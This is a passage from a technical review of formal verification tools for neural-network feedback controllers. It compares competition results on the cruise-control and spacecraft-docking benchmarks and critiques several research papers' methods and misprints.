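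The competition does not rank the tools, and its own data support that choice. In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported results for all three tools in one table, with the fastest time for each benchmark in bold. JuliaReach was by far the fastest on the cruise controller. But on a ReLU controller for TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to steady, it took 1,491 s, compared with 22 s for NNV and 25 s for CORA. The order of the tools on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to their order on another. The three later reports give each tool a separate table.

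### Spacecraft docking, a problem that stays hard

One benchmark in the same suite has resisted every sound tool. A small spacecraft approaches another, and a neural network sets its thrust once per second. For 40 s its speed must stay within a limit that depends on the distance between the two craft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. On paper the problem doesn't look much worse than cruise control. It has forty control periods instead of fifty, four state variables instead of six, and equations of motion that are entirely linear. Its network is larger, with two layers of 256 tanh neurons.

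Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. A tool has to compare the lengths of the velocity and position vectors, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. In cruise control, a tool only has to bound one weighted sum of the state variables.

A second cause appears to be the small margin for error. In the least favourable corner of the initial set, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moves at 0.396 m/s, less than 2% below the limit of 0.403 m/s there. If a tool overestimates each of the two velocity components by a little more than 0.005 m/s at that point, it can no longer prove the property. In the cruise-control problem, a tool can be wrong by many metres and still prove the property.

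JuliaReach's results support this explanation. It can't prove the docking property for the full initial set, but it succeeds when its developers halve the range of starting velocities. Halving the range leaves the property just as nonlinear but makes the initial margin in the worst corner about 28 times as large. CORA fails in another way. Its simulated runs look stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". A curved boundary can't cause that, because CORA computes the set before comparing it with the boundary.

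A tool can also make progress while its verdict stays "unknown". In 2022 and 2023, JuliaReach could prove the docking property only for starting positions between 87 and 89 m along each axis and velocity components of up to 0.01 m/s. Since 2024 it has covered the full range of positions, 70 to 106 m, but only with velocity components of up to 0.14 m/s, while the benchmark requires 0.28 m/s.

### Why the suite has stayed the same

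The 2025 and 2026 editions reused all twelve benchmarks from 2024. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explained that some were still unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues gave the same reason and added that a stable suite lets the community track progress from year to year.

Both reasons are stronger for the suite as a whole than for the cruise controller, which is solved and whose verification times have nearly levelled off. By contrast, CORA's time on a quadrotor problem with twelve state variables fell from 358 s in 2023 to 33 s in 2026 on the same server. CROWN-Reach needs almost an hour for that problem, and JuliaReach can't verify it for the full initial set.

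The organisers have made benchmarks harder before. For 2024 they revised three, including the inverted pendulum but not the cruise controller. The pendulum's controller originally violated its property from some starting states, so a tool only had to find one run that violated it, which NNV did in 2.85 s in 2023. The revised version reduces the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175, and the controller now satisfies the property. A tool must therefore prove the property for the whole initial set. NNV took 471 s to do this in 2024, dividing the initial set into 1,400 pieces.

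For future editions, Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding properties. The networks in the current suite have at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons, and tools can handle much larger networks when they analyse them without a plant. Sasaki and colleagues also want a standard file format that states each benchmark's initial set, control period and property. Entrants now take these from a plain text description.

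## Studies outside the competition

Researchers also test new methods on the cruise-control problem in their own papers. Some use the original benchmark, while others change the cars' equations, the starting ranges or the network.

### An interval method that keeps the hold

immrax's competition entries let the network react continuously, but an earlier tool by the same three researchers kept the 0.1 s hold. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, verified the property for the full initial set in 0.398 s, averaged over 100 runs. They list 1.388 s for POLAR and 0.255 s for JuliaReach on the same problem.

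ReachMM uses interval bounds, as immrax does, and can account for the network in two ways. The simpler method bounds the network's command first, then uses that range to bound the cars' motion. The other also tracks how the command offsets changes in the state, which takes more computation. The simpler method was enough for the cruise controller.

The proof has a small gap because ReachMM advances its bounds in plain Euler steps of 0.01 s without allowing for the error of each step. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so the half-metre shift from steps of 0.1 s should fall to about 5 cm. This is far smaller than the margin of many metres, but a strict proof would have to include it.

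The paper also misprints the property, multiplying the time gap by the ego car's position instead of its speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s would violate the condition as printed within two seconds. The paper also lists the cars' relative acceleration as a network input where the benchmark has the ego car's speed. This is probably another misprint, but if the code also used relative acceleration, ReachMM verified a different closed loop from the benchmark's.

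Plain intervals work less well elsewhere in the suite. On one version of TORA, the cart with the rotating weight, ReachMM took 5.6 s, compared with 0.14 s for POLAR. Jafarpour and colleagues could not verify most of the other benchmarks because the bounds grew too wide over their longer time spans.

### Fifty rounds as one graph

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) converted the 2025 competition suite into discrete-time systems and ran six tools on it, including their own, CLIPPER. CLIPPER treats all fifty control periods as one computation graph, in which copies of the network alternate with copies of the plant. It encloses every nonlinear term between two linear functions, so software written to bound neural networks can also bound the cars' motion. The drag term suits this method because two parallel lines can enclose it in a band only 0.0025 m/s²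 thick, even over a speed range of 10 m/s.

If the bounds are too loose for a proof, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and bounds each half separately. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, continues until CLIPPER has proved every part or found a violation. Most tools that split a closed-loop problem divide the initial set, but CLIPPER can also divide the set of states at a later step. It can split on a neuron's input too, though it never did so on the competition's benchmarks, whose networks are small.

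The cruise controller gave these results:

| Tool | Verdict in discrete time | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | verified | 0.5 s |
| immrax | verified | 10.0 s |
| OvertPoly | verified | 12.0 s |
| CORA | verified | 60.4 s |
| OVERTVerify | verified | 111.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | inconclusive | – |

OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are mixed-integer tools, like OVERT in the 2020 competition.

The table does not reliably show how the other three tools perform on the original benchmark. In the competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each verify it in about 3 s. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues patched its source code to replace its integration of the differential equations with the discrete update. They ran CORA with a coarser setting than its developers use, because the developers' setting made it crash partway through. They checked the remaining settings against each tool's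 own competition scripts. CLIPPER's time of half a second is still a strong result, particularly compared with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which were built for discrete time.

The conversion uses forward Euler steps of 0.1 s, which delay the car's response. A new command affects the ego car's acceleration after 0.1 s, its speed after 0.2 s and its position after 0.3 s. In the differential equations, all three start to change immediately. As a result, the last of the fifty commands can't affect the verdict for the discrete model.

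A proof for the discrete-time model therefore covers 51 instants of a motion slightly different from the benchmark's. To extend the proof to the benchmark, someone would have to bound the difference between the two motions, both at those instants and between them, and show that the safety margin exceeds that bound.

Converting between continuous and discrete time looks easy for the cruise controller, but it can change whether a controller succeeds. Akinwande and colleagues found by simulation that the inverted pendulum's controller, which succeeds in continuous time with a held command, fails in the discrete version.

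### Changing the cars' equations

In their 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues tested one controller, a network with the same layout as the benchmark's, on two models of the cars. The first model advanced in steps of 0.1 s and left out drag, which made it linear. The second was the benchmark's nonlinear, continuous-time model.

Tran and colleagues used the harsher scenario, in which the lead car brakes with a command of −5 m/s². The lead car started at a position of 90 to 92 m, and the ego car started at 30 to 31 m with a speed of 30 to 30.5 m/s. The researchers divided the lead car's starting speed, which ranged from 24 to 30 m/s, into six intervals of 1 m/s.

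With the linear model, NNV proved the property for the three slices above 27 m/s and reported the three slower ones as unsafe. With the nonlinear model, it reported all six as unsafe, and the runs took 22.7 times as long on average. Tran and colleagues, who had trained the network on the linear model, called the safety results surprising and concluded that adding a little friction had made the network much less safe.

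Drag alone is a weak explanation. If the network gave the same commands in both models, drag would set each car back by less than half a metre in 5 s, and the gap would change by even less because drag slows both cars. Drag could turn a safe result into an unsafe one only if the gap was already within about half a metre of the required distance. That is possible, because a cruise controller restoring its spacing targets the required distance with no extra margin. The paper does not give the margins needed to tell whether this happened.

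The unsafe verdicts don't contradict the competition's proofs, because they concern a much harsher scenario. In the worst corner of the fastest slice, an ego car that held its speed would be about 0.25 m behind the lead car after 5 s. In the competition's worst corner, it would still be 67.5 m behind. To meet the property in the harsher scenario, the ego car would need a constant acceleration command of about −3.2 m/s² from the start, but the MathWorks example doesn't allow its controller to brake harder than −3 m/s².

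In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) replaced part of the plant with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network computes the rate of change of the state. They trained the network on simulation data to predict only how the two cars' accelerations change, and kept the existing equations that link position, speed and acceleration. They did not change the cruise controller.

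| Plant | Verdict | Computed set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | verified | smallest | 14.9 s |
| Learned linear model | verified | largest | 0.86 s |
| Learned nonlinear model | verified | in between | 998.7 s |

The learned models receive the cars' accelerations and commands but not their speeds, so they can't reproduce drag exactly. The rest of the plant is linear, so a linear model is a natural choice, and it allowed Manzanas Lopez and colleagues to use fast star-set methods for the plant. The nonlinear model replaces one squared term with two layers of tanh functions, and verifying the system with this model took 67 times as long as with the original equations.

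These proofs apply to the learned models of the cars. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found the computed sets largely similar for all three plants, but they did not bound the learned models' error. Without such a bound, the 0.86 s proof can't be taken as a proof about the original equations.

### Smaller networks and other starting ranges

In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) used a different controller, with two layers of 20 tanh neurons and a control period of 0.2 s. They set the drag coefficient to 0.001, ten times the benchmark's value. The lead car started at 94 to 96 m and the ego car at 10 to 11 m, both travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car braked as in the benchmark.

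The method uses simulation to decide where to compute tighter bounds. It first runs the network on sample inputs, 100,000 in this case, and records the range of the outputs. It then computes guaranteed output bounds for a box of inputs. If these bounds lie inside the recorded range, the box can't widen the final result, so the method leaves it whole. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half, down to a minimum size. The samples only guide the splitting, so the final bounds remain guaranteed.

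On a network for a robot arm, the method needed 397 boxes, compared with 16,384 for uniform splitting, and cut the time from 4.43 s to 0.14 s. For the cruise controller, Xiang and colleagues combined the method with CORA and proved the property for 5 s, but did not report a run time. This scenario is also undemanding, because an ego car that held its speed would have at least 56 m of clear road after 5 s, compared with a required distance of about 52 m.

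A network can also be too large to verify quickly, and one remedy is to verify a smaller network in its place. The developers of ReachNN* did this in the 2020 competition, but their proof applied only to the smaller network. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, aimed to extend the result to the original. They build a combined network that runs both controllers on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. Bounding its output gives the largest possible difference, ρ, between the two commands. The tool then analyzes the system with the small network as its controller, widening the network's range of commands by ρ.

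Xiang and Shao replaced a controller that had five layers of 20 ReLU neurons with one that had two layers of 5, and obtained ρ = 1.0234. They used the same starting ranges and drag coefficient as the 2020 study, but a control period of 0.01 s and a time span of only 3 s. Computing the reachable set took 1.099 s, down from 12.355 s. They treat calculating ρ as a separate step that is needed only once.

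Xiang and Shao mistakenly extend the small network's range by ρ/2 in each direction, when their definition of ρ requires extending it by the full ρ. For example, if the original network's command were always exactly 1 m/s² higher than the small network's, ρ would be 1, and a margin of 0.5 would miss the true command. As published, the method doesn't guarantee that its sets contain every state of the original system.

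The correction would probably not change the verdict here. It adds about 0.51 m/s² to the possible error in the command. If that error lasted for the whole 3 s, it would reduce the safety margin by about 3.5 m, counting both the shorter gap and the longer required distance. A car that held its speed would have a margin of more than 20 m at that point.

### Proofs without a time limit

A five-second proof doesn't show whether the controller stays safe afterwards. The benchmark can't simply run for longer, because its lead car never stops braking. The car comes to a standstill after about 16.5 s, and the equations then make it drive backwards. A proof for unlimited time needs a different scenario and a different method.

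In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use a formal logic for systems that combine programs with differential equations. They start from a condition that guarantees safety and a rule for which commands preserve it, instead of computing the states step by step. If the condition holds at the start and every command preserves it until the next command, it always holds.

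A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the lead car keeps a constant speed and the ego car is closing in on it at w metres per second. The ego car can brake at up to B, without delay, and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. It can avoid a collision as long as the gap d satisfies

d ≥ w²/(2B),

because the right-hand side is the distance it needs to shed its extra speed. With w = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², that distance is 10 m. If the gap is 11 m, the car may hold its speed for one more period, which leaves exactly 10 m. It may not accelerate. If the gap is 12 m, it may accelerate at 2 m/s², since it will then have 10.99 m and need 10.40 m. Full braking always preserves the condition, so the car never runs out of permitted commands.

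The remaining question is whether the network alone outputs a permitted command in every state that satisfies the condition. This open-loop property covers a single control period, so errors cannot build up over many periods.

This approach requires someone to first find a suitable condition and prove that it works for the plant, whereas a reachability tool needs only the equations and an initial set. It also demands more of the network, which must behave correctly in every state that meets the condition, including states the system might never reach in practice. The condition usually contains squares or products, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed a way to break such questions into linear ones without losing exactness.

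One study found counterexamples for a larger cruise-control network, which are states where the network's command breaks the rule. The same network could still be proved safe over a five-second period, because the car might never reach those states from the given initial set, or the collision might happen after the five seconds.

Some driving problems have a natural end, so verifying them doesn't require a fixed time limit. Akinwande and colleagues also study an emergency-braking system in which an image-based network must stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. Their proof is complete once every speed in the computed set has fallen to zero with some distance left. The car in their model loses speed even when the network doesn't brake, so if it starts far enough from the obstacle, no command can cause a collision and they don't need to analyse the network. A cruise controller has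 no such end point, because the car is meant to keep driving.
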